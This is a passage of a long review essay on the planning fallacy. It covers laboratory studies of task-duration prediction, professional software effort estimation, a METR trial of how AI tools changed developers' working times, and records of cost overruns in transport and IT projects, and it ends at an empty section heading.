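Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, distinguish between predicting working time and predicting a finishing date, and note that people seem less prone to underestimate working time. Finishing dates also depend on interruptions, competing activities and procrastination. Researchers in several fields have studied working time under different names. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), in *From Origami to Software Development*, brought together psychologists' research on "task duration" and engineers' research on "effort estimation".

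If a job takes more hours than planned, the contractor must pay for the extra hours. If the planned hours are spread over more weeks, the wage bill may not change, although the contractor might pay more for equipment hire. The 1994 studies are therefore evidence about late projects, and only indirectly about projects that go over budget.

### The memory account

In a 2005 review, *Underestimating the Duration of Future Events*, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argued instead that people do consult the past when they predict how long a task will take, but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. People rarely time themselves, so they rely on these memories and their predictions are too low.

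Two of the three tested this account with origami. In one experiment, 45 students folded three paper rabbits without a watch or clock. The 23 who predicted the time beforehand gave a median estimate of 20 minutes and took 11. The 22 who judged it afterwards gave a median estimate of 10 minutes and had taken 13.5. The first group overestimated how long the unfamiliar task would take, and the second underestimated how long it had taken.

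In a larger experiment, 544 students folded one, three or nine rabbits. Some then estimated how long this had taken, and others estimated how long three more would take. Both kinds of estimate went from too long to too short as the students gained experience. Predictions by students who had folded nine rabbits were off by 1.4 minutes on average, compared with 2.9 minutes for those who had folded one, but the more experienced students leaned more towards underestimating.

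Kahneman and Tversky had expected people to underestimate more when a task seems unique, but the opposite happened with the rabbits. The scenario account also does not easily explain why memory was no more accurate than prediction. Paying more attention to their memories would not have improved the students' predictions.

If people mispredict because they misremember how long earlier tasks took, correcting their memories should help. In two experiments, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, told students how long they had taken on an earlier task before they predicted the time for a similar one. The tasks were counting paper and writing an essay. In a third experiment, people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades learned how long others had taken on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three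 experiments.

Griffin and Buehler replied to the 2005 review that their account makes no prediction in many of the situations where the memory account seems to predict better. Roy and colleagues answered that ignoring the past can't fully explain underestimation if people's memories of the past are wrong. They also thought that underestimation almost certainly has several causes and that the two accounts can coexist.

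Griffin and Buehler's point seems fair for the origami experiments. Folding paper in a laboratory for ten minutes is too short and controlled a task for interruptions, so it can't show whether people overlook them. But the memory account doesn't explain why students who remembered usually finishing a day before the deadline predicted that they would finish much earlier. In a series of experiments for an Oxford thesis, *The Planning Fallacy put into Context*, Morrissey (2019) found that people underestimated how long future tasks would take but not how long past tasks had taken, which also supports the scenario account.

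The two accounts probably apply to different predictions. Faulty memory could easily affect estimates of working time, which few people record. Finishing dates depend more on interruptions and other commitments, which people leave out of their plans.

### Short tasks and long tasks

The direction of the error also depends on how long the task is. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found that among tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes, people tended to overestimate the duration of those under two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones, whether they were remembering a task or about to do it.

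According to Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024), people underestimate the shorter tasks and overestimate the longer ones in almost all the datasets that compare estimated with actual times for companies' short internal software tasks.

Both patterns can occur in the same set of tasks because of regression to the mean. Tasks with very low estimates usually take longer than estimated, because many of those estimates are low by mistake. Tasks that took very little time usually took less than estimated, because many of them went unusually well. Short tasks therefore look underestimated when researchers group them by estimate and overestimated when they group them by actual time. Roy and Christenfeld grouped tasks by actual time. If the company analyses grouped them by estimate, that difference would explain much of the contradiction.

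### Goals, motives and audiences

Buehler and colleagues suggested that predicting an optimistic date might lead someone to finish earlier than they otherwise would, even if they miss the date. The evidence for this in these studies is weak. The origami students who made a prediction first were faster than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the tutorial study, linking the past to the present led people to predict finishing 1.5 days later than the control group predicted, but the two groups finished at about the same time.

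People may also have reasons to be optimistic. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and that this pleasure outweighs the average harm from planning badly. The model predicts that people who can commit themselves to a deadline will choose one that makes them spread out the work, though less evenly than a realistic person would. Buehler and colleagues similarly noted that the students doing the tutorial may have had little to lose by finishing later than they predicted, as long as they met the deadline.

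Someone might also give an early date to make a good impression. In the second of their 1994 studies, Buehler and colleagues told half of the students that the purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions. These students were just as optimistic as the others, which suggests that they believed their predictions. But all the students knew that a researcher would see their predictions, so the study can't show what they would have predicted in private.

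### Planning backwards

If people base their predictions on a story, changing how they construct the story should change the prediction. Wiese and colleagues tested backward planning, in which people start with the finished task and work back through the steps. In the first of four experiments, 232 students imagined that it was 2 p.m. and they had a dinner date at 8 p.m. They listed what they would do to get ready, working from 8 back to 2, from 2 forward to 8, or in any order they liked, then predicted when they would be ready.

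In all four experiments, people who planned backwards predicted later finishing times than the other groups. Only the fourth compared predictions with actual finishing times, and there the backward planners' predictions were less optimistic relative to when they finished. Their answers to other questions suggested that planning backwards may make people think more about obstacles and interruptions. A smaller average bias doesn't necessarily mean smaller individual errors, as the tutorial study showed.

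Other ways of improving plans have had mixed results, according to Wiese and colleagues' summary of earlier research. Breaking a task into parts reduced the bias in some studies but not others, and it seems to help less when there are few parts or the task is far in the future. Asking people to think about obstacles sometimes led to later predictions and sometimes had no effect. Asking for a detailed plan can make people more optimistic, which would follow from the scenario account if the details are all about how the task will succeed.

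### From students to paid experts

Since 1994, psychologists have found that people underestimated how long they would take to do their Christmas shopping, fill in tax forms and build a computer stand, which shows that the error isn't limited to coursework. Most of these studies used new tasks instead of repeating the original studies exactly, so they provide little evidence of how large the original effects would be in a bigger sample.

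These students chose their own dates, did the work themselves and usually faced no penalty for being wrong. Paid experts often estimate hours or costs, and a client may hold them to the figure. They also have more practice than the students, but if the origami results apply to them, practice could make their estimates more consistent but still too low. An expert with accurate timesheets has less need to rely on memory.

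More information may not help experts judge how accurate their estimates are. In experiments on estimating task durations, Lorko, Servatka and Zhang varied the information people received beforehand and found no effect on their confidence.

A programmer who estimates their own work while working on several projects is in much the same position as the students. An estimator who prices a school for another company to build is more like the observers in the fifth study, who were too pessimistic. If that estimator's figures are too low, the scenario account is less likely to be the main reason, because they aren't planning their own work.

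## Studies of professionals estimating work and schedules

In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky cited only one study of experts estimating how long a job would take, J. B. Kidd's 1970 paper on repair times at power stations, and they gave no figures from it. One study of one kind of job is weak evidence for a claim about experts in general. Repair times are also unusually hard to estimate, because an engineer may have to name a completion date before finding everything that is broken.

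Kidd and Morgan (1969), in *The Use of Subjective Probability Estimates in Assessing Project Completion Times*, agreed with earlier researchers that there was little evidence that estimates become more accurate as the start of work approaches. If that holds generally, planning a job for longer teaches people little about how long it will take.

Most later research on professional estimators concerns software. Developers estimate effort, meaning the hours of work a job will take, and managers turn those hours into prices and delivery dates. Magne Jørgensen, of the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, has run many of the experiments. His *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* reports that developers mostly estimate by judgement. According to Shape of Code, most academic research on software estimation rests on tiny datasets, and Jørgensen is the one person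 doing good research. If so, knowledge about professional estimators depends heavily on one Norwegian group.

### How far software projects overrun

In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen concluded that 60% to 80% of software projects take more effort or more time than planned. The average overrun was 30% to 40% in most surveys, far below the 89% that the consultancy Standish Group reported.

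In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) report less alarming results from their 2012 review, which covered many kinds of work. Estimates were typically off by 20% to 30% but showed no overall bias towards optimism. Estimates for small software tasks were unbiased or even pessimistic. Estimates for software projects of at least 100 working hours were optimistic, as expected, with a median overrun of about 20%.

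A median overrun of 20% and an average overrun of 30% to 40% can both be right. A job planned for two hours can run six hours over, but it can't finish six hours early, so a few very large overruns pull the average up. If nine projects run 20% over and a tenth takes three times its estimate, the median overrun is 20% and the average is 38%.

Some of the optimism on large projects may come from how researchers measure project size. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies of project size and overruns. All seven that measured size by the hours or money spent found that larger projects were underestimated more. Those that measured size by the estimate found little or no underestimation of larger projects. Regression to the mean would produce this difference, as it would with short and long tasks. In controlled experiments, where the researcher sets the size, people underestimate larger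 tasks more, but those tasks are tiny compared with a real project.

Professionals can also be pessimistic when optimism would hurt them. Restaurant staff, for example, tend to exaggerate how long customers will wait for a table, because customers who wait longer than promised get angry.

### Low bids

A manager at a software company complained, "We only win contracts when we have been overoptimistic." Economists call this the winner's curse. A client who picks a low bid will usually see an overrun, even if the companies' estimates were unbiased on average.

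Low bids can also come from companies that don't understand the job. In one study that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, 35 software companies bid for the same project. The 17 that had taken part in a preliminary study of the project bid about 70% more on average than the others. Companies with experience of similar projects bid about 60% more than those without. A client who chose the lowest bid would have tended to pick a company that had overlooked some of the work.

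But a low estimate is sometimes accurate. Jørgensen had seven companies bid for the same project and then had all of them complete it. The company with the lowest estimate, 18% of the median, turned out to be the most competent and finished on time and within its predicted hours. For typical software contracts with five to ten bidders, Jørgensen calculated that adding about 15% to the estimate might compensate for the winner's curse.

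Some low estimates are deliberate. In a survey of information technology professionals, 66% reported lying in connection with predictions of cost and time, but researchers in another study found that such distortion was rare. Both samples were small, and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen conclude that nobody knows how often deception is the main reason for a low estimate.

### What clients expect and how they ask

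A client's expectations can sway even an estimator who has no wish to please. In one experiment, Jørgensen and a colleague gave software professionals the same task to estimate but different information about how long the client thought it would take, and told them all to disregard the client's figure.

| Client's expectation | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| None given | 160 hours |
| 800 hours | 300 hours |
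| 40 hours | 100 hours |
| 4 hours | 60 hours |

An absurd figure of four hours lowered estimates more than a plausible 40 hours did. In another experiment, the customer's figure strongly affected the professionals even though they knew that the customer was not competent to predict the time. When asked, they said it had affected them little or not at all.

The way a client asks for an estimate also affects it. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik found that professionals gave much lower estimates when asked how much they could complete in a given number of hours than when asked how many hours the work would take. In one comparison, professionals given 20 hours thought they could complete about 20% of a project, which implies a total of 100 hours. Those given 100 hours thought they could complete 50%, which implies 200.

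Estimates also depend on the unit used. Jørgensen had 74 software professionals estimate two tasks, with half of the professionals using hours and half using workdays. Those using workdays gave higher estimates, averaging the equivalent of 88 hours against 45 for the smaller task and 335 against 224 for the larger.

These effects shrink when the estimate is real work. When Jørgensen and a colleague paid software companies for second opinions on a project and planted misleading information in some of the descriptions, the companies reacted less than participants in laboratory studies usually do. The strongest effect came from a line saying that the work should be finished within three weeks of starting. It lowered estimates, although a tight deadline requires more people and therefore more hours of coordination. Padding the description with irrelevant text had no effect on the companies. In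 an earlier experiment, however, adding irrelevant paragraphs about a dating company to a specification raised developers' median estimate from 66 hours to 90.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also describe a Norwegian public agency that invited bids for a software project and announced a budget of €25 million. The bids came in close to that figure. The project had cost around €80 million when the agency cancelled it, but the agency later restarted the work and got a good system. They treat this as a case of anchoring, but companies that want a contract have a reason to bid near the client's budget whatever they think the work will cost.

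These experiments are good evidence that professionals anchor on other people's figures. But none tested the effect of a planner's own first figure, so Block and Harper's objection applies to them too.

### Developers' minimum and maximum estimates

Project managers often ask for a minimum and a maximum as well as a best estimate, and use them to decide how much to hold in reserve. In *Better Sure than Safe*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken checked whether the actual effort falls within these ranges as often as it should.

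Of more than 100 projects at six organisations, about 30% had used minimum and maximum estimates for individual activities, and only three of those projects had recorded the hours worked in a way that allowed a comparison with the estimates. Most developers who give ranges therefore never find out how accurate their ranges are.

In the three usable projects, developers had given effort ranges for 49 activities, meant to be wide enough that the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside them. The three projects' ranges contained the actual effort for 33%, 44% and 21% of activities. In one project, the ranges were on average about 35% as wide as the estimates, so an activity estimated at 100 hours had a range about 35 hours wide. To include the actual effort 90% of the time, that range would have had to be about 300 hours wide.

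As in the almanac experiments, the developers were too sure of their figures but not biased in either direction. Activities fell below the minimum slightly more often than they exceeded the maximum. Estimates for the whole projects were off by only 6%, 13% and 15%, presumably because errors on different activities partly cancelled out.

In the next study, 20 professionals at a Norwegian software firm read the specification of a whole project that their company had completed but that they weren't familiar with. Each estimated the effort and gave a 90% range. The project had taken about 2,400 hours, and all 20 estimates were too low. Only two of the ranges included the actual figure.

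| Role | People | Median estimate | Ranges that held the actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement manager (contracts and clients) | 5 | 1,550 hours | 2 |
| User interaction designer | 5 | 1,260 hours | 0 |
| Project manager | 5 | 960 hours | 0 |
| Software developer | 5 | 660 hours | 0 |

The professionals then discussed the project in teams of four, with one person from each role. The teams' average estimate was 1,548 hours, compared with 1,088 for individuals, and two of the five team ranges included the actual effort. The teams' ranges did better because their best estimates were higher, not because the ranges were generally wider.

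The project may have gone worse than most, and 20 people's misjudgements of one project are closer to a single observation than to 20. The project's leader reported no exceptional problems, but the company had originally estimated 1,240 hours, so it had underestimated the work too. A rule of thumb from the Software Engineering Laboratory at NASA, the US space agency, would have done better than judgement. At the end of the requirements stage, it sets the minimum at half the estimate and the maximum at twice the estimate. Applied to the 20 individual estimates, it gives eight ranges that extend to at least 2,400 hours, including one that ends exactly there.

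Unlike the observers in Buehler and colleagues' tutorial study, the professionals were far too optimistic when estimating other people's work, so distance from the work does not always make people cautious. The professionals had no one else's prediction to doubt, only a specification, which lists what a system must do but not what will go wrong.

### Why the ranges are so narrow

Part of the trouble is that people attach little meaning to the confidence percentages. Jørgensen and colleagues asked four groups, 105 computer science students in all, for an estimate and a range at 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% confidence. The median range width was 0.8 times the estimate in the 50% group and 0.7 times in each of the others. If 0.8 were right for 50% confidence and outcomes were normally distributed, a 99% range would have to be about 3.1 times the estimate. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest, based on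 several studies of software work, that people's minimum-maximum ranges usually contain the actual value 50% to 70% of the time, whatever confidence level they are asked for.

Narrow ranges also make a good impression. One developer told Jørgensen and colleagues that a manager would take a very wide range as "a total lack of competence". To test this, the researchers showed 37 professionals with some management experience the records of two imaginary developers who had estimated the same five tasks. Their best estimates were identical, but one gave narrow 90% ranges that included the actual effort for three tasks, while the other gave wide 90% ranges that included it for four. Thirty-five of the 37 preferred the developer with narrow ranges, and 29 thought that this developer knew more about the tasks.

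Kahneman and Tversky attributed overly narrow ranges to how people think. A developer in a software company, however, may know that a range is too narrow and give it anyway. The two causes need different remedies, since training in probability won't help a developer who expects a lower rating for giving an honest range. In 13 student projects, where the students knew that nobody expected them to be precise, their 90% ranges included the actual effort 62% of the time, a higher rate than the professionals achieved.

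Jørgensen, in *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty*, proposes that someone other than the estimator choose the minimum and maximum effort that matter for the plan or bid, and that the estimator then judge how likely the project is to exceed them. This resembles the laboratory finding that people are less overconfident when they judge a range than when they produce one. The method works for wide ranges, such as half to twice the estimate, but fails for narrow ones. Developers asked about a range of 10% either side of their estimate thought it at least 60% likely to contain the actual effort, but it did so for 15% of projects.

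### Building an estimate from parts or from past projects

The software developers in the 20-person study had the technical knowledge and gave the lowest estimates. Jørgensen and colleagues noticed that the developers broke the work into much more detailed lists than the engagement managers and designers did. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's account of what the internal approach leaves out. But the study had only five people in each role, and the developers normally estimated only their own part of a project.

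Experiments on breaking work into parts have given mixed results. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe two in which people gave either a separate estimate for each office task or one estimate for the whole group of tasks. The separate estimates always added up to more, which improved accuracy only when people tended to underestimate. In the first experiment, where people tended to overestimate, the separate estimates were 9% and 10% too high, compared with 2% and 5% for the grouped ones. In the second, where they tended to underestimate, the separate estimates were exactly right or 8% too low, compared with 13% and 26% too low for the grouped ones. In a study of software tasks, estimates built from parts were higher but less accurate.

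Checklists are a cheaper way to catch forgotten tasks. On average, project estimates were 10% too low when estimators used a checklist and 38% too low when they didn't. Companies that use checklists may also be more careful in other ways, so the difference probably overstates the effect of the checklist itself.

Estimating from a similar past project works best when there is a very similar one. When there isn't, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen think that adding up estimates of the parts may be more accurate. Even a close match can mislead. A large government organisation finished a software project smoothly with an exceptionally skilled team, then used its hours as the estimate for a similar project with a more ordinary team. The second project overran so badly that the organisation had to cut what it delivered. An estimator can't learn from a single past project how much such projects vary.

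The best-known example of professionals who didn't consult the past at all is Kahneman's curriculum committee, whose members expected to finish in about two years and took eight. A recollection like this can show that even a specialist who knows how earlier projects went can make the mistake. It can't show how common the mistake is, because hardly anyone would retell the story of a committee that finished on time. It also can't show why the project took so long. The members may have misjudged the work, or they may have judged it well and then spent less time on it than they had planned.

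### Developers' forecasts about AI tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared professionals' forecasts with measured working times. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, established software projects whose code is public. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A virtual coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

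| Who predicted | Change in working time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at .64 for tasks with AI and .59 for tasks without. But they misjudged how AI affected their completion times, and they still misjudged it after doing the work. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so none could compare the two times directly. The outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', although the experts knew the study's design and were paid for accuracy.

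This study mainly tests beliefs about a new tool. It does not test base-rate neglect, because the developers had no record of similar tasks with and without AI that they could have neglected. It shows how people can hold on to a confident, widely shared expectation through weeks of contrary experience when nobody compares the times.

The slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025 and may not apply to later ones. METR (2026) ran a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers from the first study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, they took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably underestimated the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they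 had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

AI tools have improved since then. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using an older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI. The developers' forecast of 24% may have been about right a year later, which shows how hard it is to find a reference class for a tool that changes this fast.

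### What experience and feedback change

Software professionals who have worked on similar projects give more accurate estimates, largely because they can list more of the activities a project will need. Total years in the profession make little difference. Experience can also turn overestimates into underestimates. Pianists who predicted how long they would take to play their own pieces overestimated by 48% for pieces they had recently learned and by 11% for pieces they knew well, but underestimated by 19% for pieces they knew extremely well. The students who folded paper rabbits also went from overestimating to underestimating.

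Feedback has done little to improve best estimates. The Personal Software Process is a training programme in which developers record their estimates and actual times and analyse the differences. Independent researchers found that it did not make estimates more accurate. Jørgensen and a colleague also found no improvement when developers held sessions to reflect on what had gone wrong.

Ranges improve more with feedback. In one experiment, software professionals gave 90% ranges for 30 tasks that other developers had already completed, and learned the actual time after each. Their ranges included the actual time for 64% of the first ten tasks, 70% of the next ten and 81% of the last ten. People learn less from feedback on their own work. Developers who estimated and then completed five tasks remained strongly overconfident. Other developers, who saw one person's results on the first three tasks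 and judged the last two, were highly accurate. They may have relied on those results because they had no other information.

Some professionals correct their own estimates without training. One told Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen that a task felt like 40 hours, but that tasks usually took about 50% longer than they felt, so 60 was realistic. A carpenter they knew doubled the time that felt safe. Both were using distributional information about their own errors. Researchers have not tested how well this works.

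Accuracy can also improve for reasons unrelated to judgement. Developers' estimates became more accurate in companies that included accuracy in performance reviews, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen warn that people may have adjusted the work to fit the estimate, by leaving out features or lowering quality.

Of the errors that Kahneman and Tversky described, overly narrow ranges have the strongest support in studies of professionals, and the cause may be as much social as mental. Anchoring also appears in these studies, though its effect is weaker in paid work. Researchers have hardly tested whether professional estimators neglect base rates or make forecasts that are too extreme. Testing the first would require giving estimators the overruns of similar past projects and seeing how far their estimates move. Testing the second would require comparing many estimates with outcomes within one class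 of project, and few organisations keep such records. One study gives some reason to expect such errors. Jørgensen and a colleague found that a rule based only on whether a software maintenance task was small or large predicted major unexpected problems better than the experienced developers who were about to do the work.

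## Records of cost and time overruns in finished projects

A large public project has at least two recorded cost figures, the budget that politicians approved and the final bill. Comparing these figures across hundreds of projects avoids a weakness of the laboratory studies, in which the tasks are small and little depends on the answers. But the final bill also includes costs that nobody misjudged, such as a station that the city added later. Most researchers accept that big projects usually cost more than their first budgets, but they have argued for more than twenty years about why.

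### The 258 transport projects

The best-known figures come from *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002). The three researchers spent four years collecting the costs of roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. They found data on 343 projects but rejected 46 because the supposed final cost dated from before the project had opened, 27 because they couldn't establish that the data were reliable, and 12 because the projects were too old for a dependable price index. The remaining 258 projects were in 20 countries, opened between 1927 and 1998, and cost about $90 billion altogether.

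For each project, Flyvbjerg and colleagues calculated how far the actual construction cost, after adjusting for inflation, exceeded the estimate available at the time of the decision to build.

| Type of project | Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

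Actual costs were higher than estimated in 86% of the projects, and the overruns were much larger than the underruns.

These projects aren't a random sample, because the researchers could only use those with available data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues thought the true average overrun was probably larger. Authorities that keep good records may also manage projects well, and managers with embarrassing results have a reason to withhold them. Among road projects, a set from Sweden's national auditor had larger overruns than the sample as a whole. The sample could also overstate overruns if auditors and researchers look into some projects because they went wrong.

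The finding that has most influenced the argument about causes is that estimates did not seem to improve over time. For the 111 projects with a known year of decision, the researchers found no significant relationship between that year and the overrun. They also found none for 246 projects when they used the year of completion. They concluded that estimators had learned nothing in 70 years, which is a strong conclusion to draw from the lack of a significant trend. With 111 projects and a standard deviation of 39 points, the difference between the average overruns of the earlier and later halves has a standard error of about 7 points, so the first test could easily have missed an improvement of 10 points. The second test had a better chance of detecting one, and together the two tests make a large improvement unlikely.

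The records contain less information about delays than about costs. In a second study of the same database, *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2004) found that cost overruns increased by about 4.6 percentage points for each year between the decision to build and the opening. That period is how long a project took, which may differ from how late it was. The finding also doesn't show that taking longer makes projects more expensive. Prices and plans have more time to change during a long project, but a problem such as bad ground can make a project both longer and more expensive.

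The database has since grown from 258 projects to 806 and then to 2,062, and now includes benefits as well as costs. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) report in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the original results held across more countries, project types and years. The larger sets include the original projects, so they aren't fully independent tests, but most of their projects are new.

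Other researchers have found very different averages. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) lists some much smaller overruns from earlier studies, including an average of 7.9% in James Odeck's 2004 study of Norwegian roads, where smaller projects had larger percentage overruns than bigger ones. By contrast, road projects funded by US development aid went over budget by 135% on average. Any single figure for the average overrun of public works therefore depends on the type of project, the country and the way of measuring.

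### Extreme overruns

*What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) sums up the record of very large projects as an "iron law" of "over budget, over time, over and over again". The size of the overruns varies widely. If overruns followed a normal curve with the average and standard deviation of the 258 transport projects, only about one project in 200,000 would go more than 200% over budget. But Denver's international airport went 200% over budget and Boston's Big Dig, a road tunnel scheme, went 220% over (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018, *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*). The Sydney Opera House went 1,400% over.

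Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, examined these extremes in 5,392 information technology projects. They found that overruns followed a power law, which means that, for large overruns,

share of projects with an overrun above x ≈ constant × x^(−α)

where α is a number estimated from the data. Under this rule, doubling the size of the overrun always divides the share of projects by the same factor, 2^α. If α were 1.5, for instance, overruns above 400% would be about a third as common as overruns above 200%. Under a normal curve with the transport figures, they would practically never happen.

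A power law also makes averages hard to interpret. When α is 2 or less, the standard deviation of a sample never settles as projects are added, because eventually one is extreme enough to change it. Two organisations could do equally well on ordinary projects and have very different averages because one of them had a disaster.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that extreme overruns in IT projects occur because the parts of a system depend on each other. In their computer simulation, a problem in one component set off problems in connected components, and occasionally the chain spread through much of the system. A planner who has managed ten ordinary projects may never have seen such a chain, so even accurately remembered experience will usually make the risk look smaller than it is.

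Researchers shouldn't throw away extreme cases. Marion Terrill and Lucille Danks of the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, removed 56 of 542 Australian projects from their data because the overruns were larger than any in a smaller set of projects they had collected by hand. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared this to designing earthquake-resistant buildings without considering the biggest earthquakes. The comparison is fair if the 56 figures were correct, and nobody appears to have shown that they were errors.

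### Why the baseline matters

An overrun is the difference between an estimate and the outcome, so its size depends on which estimate is used. Suppose a council approves a school at £10 million. During design, the council adds a sports hall and engineers discover soft ground, so the council signs a contract for £13 million. The builder finishes at £13.5 million. The overrun is correctly given as either 35%, measured from the approval, or about 4%, measured from the contract.

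The Suez Canal is an extreme example. When it opened in 1869, it had cost about 20 times the earliest estimate and three times the estimate from the year before construction began, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues. The overrun was therefore about 1,900% against the earliest estimate and 200% against the later one.

For ordinary projects too, the size of an overrun depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. In *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012), estimates rose by an average of 19.7% between the decision to build and the start of construction, but final costs were on average 4.5% below the new estimate.

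The most complete recent figures come from Sweden. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (2024; journal article 2025), Eliasson followed 292 investments in Sweden's national transport plans from 2010 to 2022. Sweden revises its twelve-year plan every four years, and a project is supposed to pass three government decisions before construction starts. Cost estimates rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first appearance in the plan and the point when it was ready to start. For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, final costs were on average only 4% above the estimate that the government used for the go-ahead, and the median was 1% above.

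Even the 60% average is well above the increase for a typical project. About 70% of the projects had some increase, but half of all projects rose by 20% or less and three-quarters by less than 50%. The most common change was close to zero, so a minority of projects with very large increases produced most of the average.

Swedish planners badly underestimate costs when a project enters the plan, but their estimates are nearly right by the go-ahead. Although the government can still cancel a project at the go-ahead, Eliasson found that it hardly ever cancels one that is already in the plan. The real decision therefore comes years earlier, when the estimate is at its worst. Flyvbjerg and colleagues made the same point about formal decisions in general, and thought that their own overrun figures were too low because of it.

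The pattern isn't universal. Eliasson cites an Italian study that found large overruns during construction even though the initial estimates were generous. One possible reason is that the authorities had added large safety margins, which left contractors room to charge more.

The measured overrun also depends on which price index researchers choose. Construction costs rose by 6% between the Swedish plans of 2014 and 2018, and by 15% between those of 2018 and 2022, when general inflation was only 7%. A project that stayed the same over the second period would look about 8% over budget if adjusted only for general inflation. Eliasson adjusted for construction costs, so the reported increases are smaller than they would look to a taxpayer comparing them with general inflation.

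### The argument over changes of scope

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction projects, attacked the 2002 study in unusually strong terms in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018). They argued that the choice between error and lying is a false one that ignores how authorities buy large structures. They objected that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns, and recommended measuring from the contract. In their view, most of the growth comes from changes in what the project includes between the first idea and the finished work.

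TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* quotes the academics' names for the two camps. "Evolutionists" explain overruns by changes in a project's scope and definition, while "psycho-strategists" explain them by deception, the planning fallacy and unjustified optimism.

The evolutionists have a good point that early estimates price a railway before anyone has designed it or drilled the ground. Some of the later increase in cost comes from additions that people wanted. The light rail Blue Line in Los Angeles, for example, got safer level crossings, better pavements and new fences after the original estimate. When a client adds to a project, its cost may exceed an estimate that was accurate for the original plan.

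Flyvbjerg and colleagues had already answered this objection in 2002. They argued that promoters often leave out safety and environmental costs that they will have to pay eventually, because a cheaper project is more likely to win approval. Flyvbjerg's team called introducing such costs a little at a time "salami tactics". If a council leaves fences out of its estimate and adds them later, the addition isn't a real change of plan.

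In their 2018 reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues accepted that changes of scope, bad weather and difficult ground cause overruns, but denied that these are "root causes". They argued that planners know from earlier projects that such things happen, yet keep allowing too little for them because of overconfidence, the planning fallacy and strategic misrepresentation, meaning deliberately low estimates made to win approval or a contract.

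This is right as advice about forecasting, because a planner can't know which surprise will turn up but can know roughly how much surprises usually add. It is less convincing as an explanation of past overruns, because it treats almost any scope change as a failure of foresight rather than a separate cause. If a council decides to add a sports hall because a new housing estate has doubled the number of pupils, it seems odd to call the cost a bias in the original estimate.

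The two sides also disagreed about overruns measured from the contract. In the Dutch and Swedish records, overruns measured from the start of construction or the go-ahead are far smaller. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues pointed out that Love's own 2012 study of 58 Australian transport projects, which used the contract as its baseline, found overruns in 55 of them. They also rejected five studies of US state highways that Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had cited, because the projects cost an average of one to five million dollars each, compared with $349 million for the 2002 sample, and because two of the studies had deliberately chosen projects with overruns.

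A dispute about sample size helped neither side. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui calculated that a representative sample would need 383 projects. The reply correctly said that the required size hardly depends on how many projects exist, but added that any size is enough once a result is statistically significant. Significance only rules out chance and can't correct for how projects got into the sample. Adding 125 projects collected the same way, to reach 383, wouldn't correct for that either.

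*The cost performance of transportation projects* (Love, Sing and colleagues, 2019) compared budgets, pre-tender estimates, contracts and final accounts for projects of a single public authority in Hong Kong, which avoids mixing countries and accounting rules. *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) argued that the support for the planning fallacy in transport comes from flawed methods and from researchers' eagerness to fit every project to one theory. Flyvbjerg's group complained that its critics had not answered its main objections. *Cost Overruns of Transportation Infrastructure Projects*, an overview chapter from 2021, rejects even the basic claim that overruns are more common than underruns.

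### Overruns from choosing the cheapest estimate

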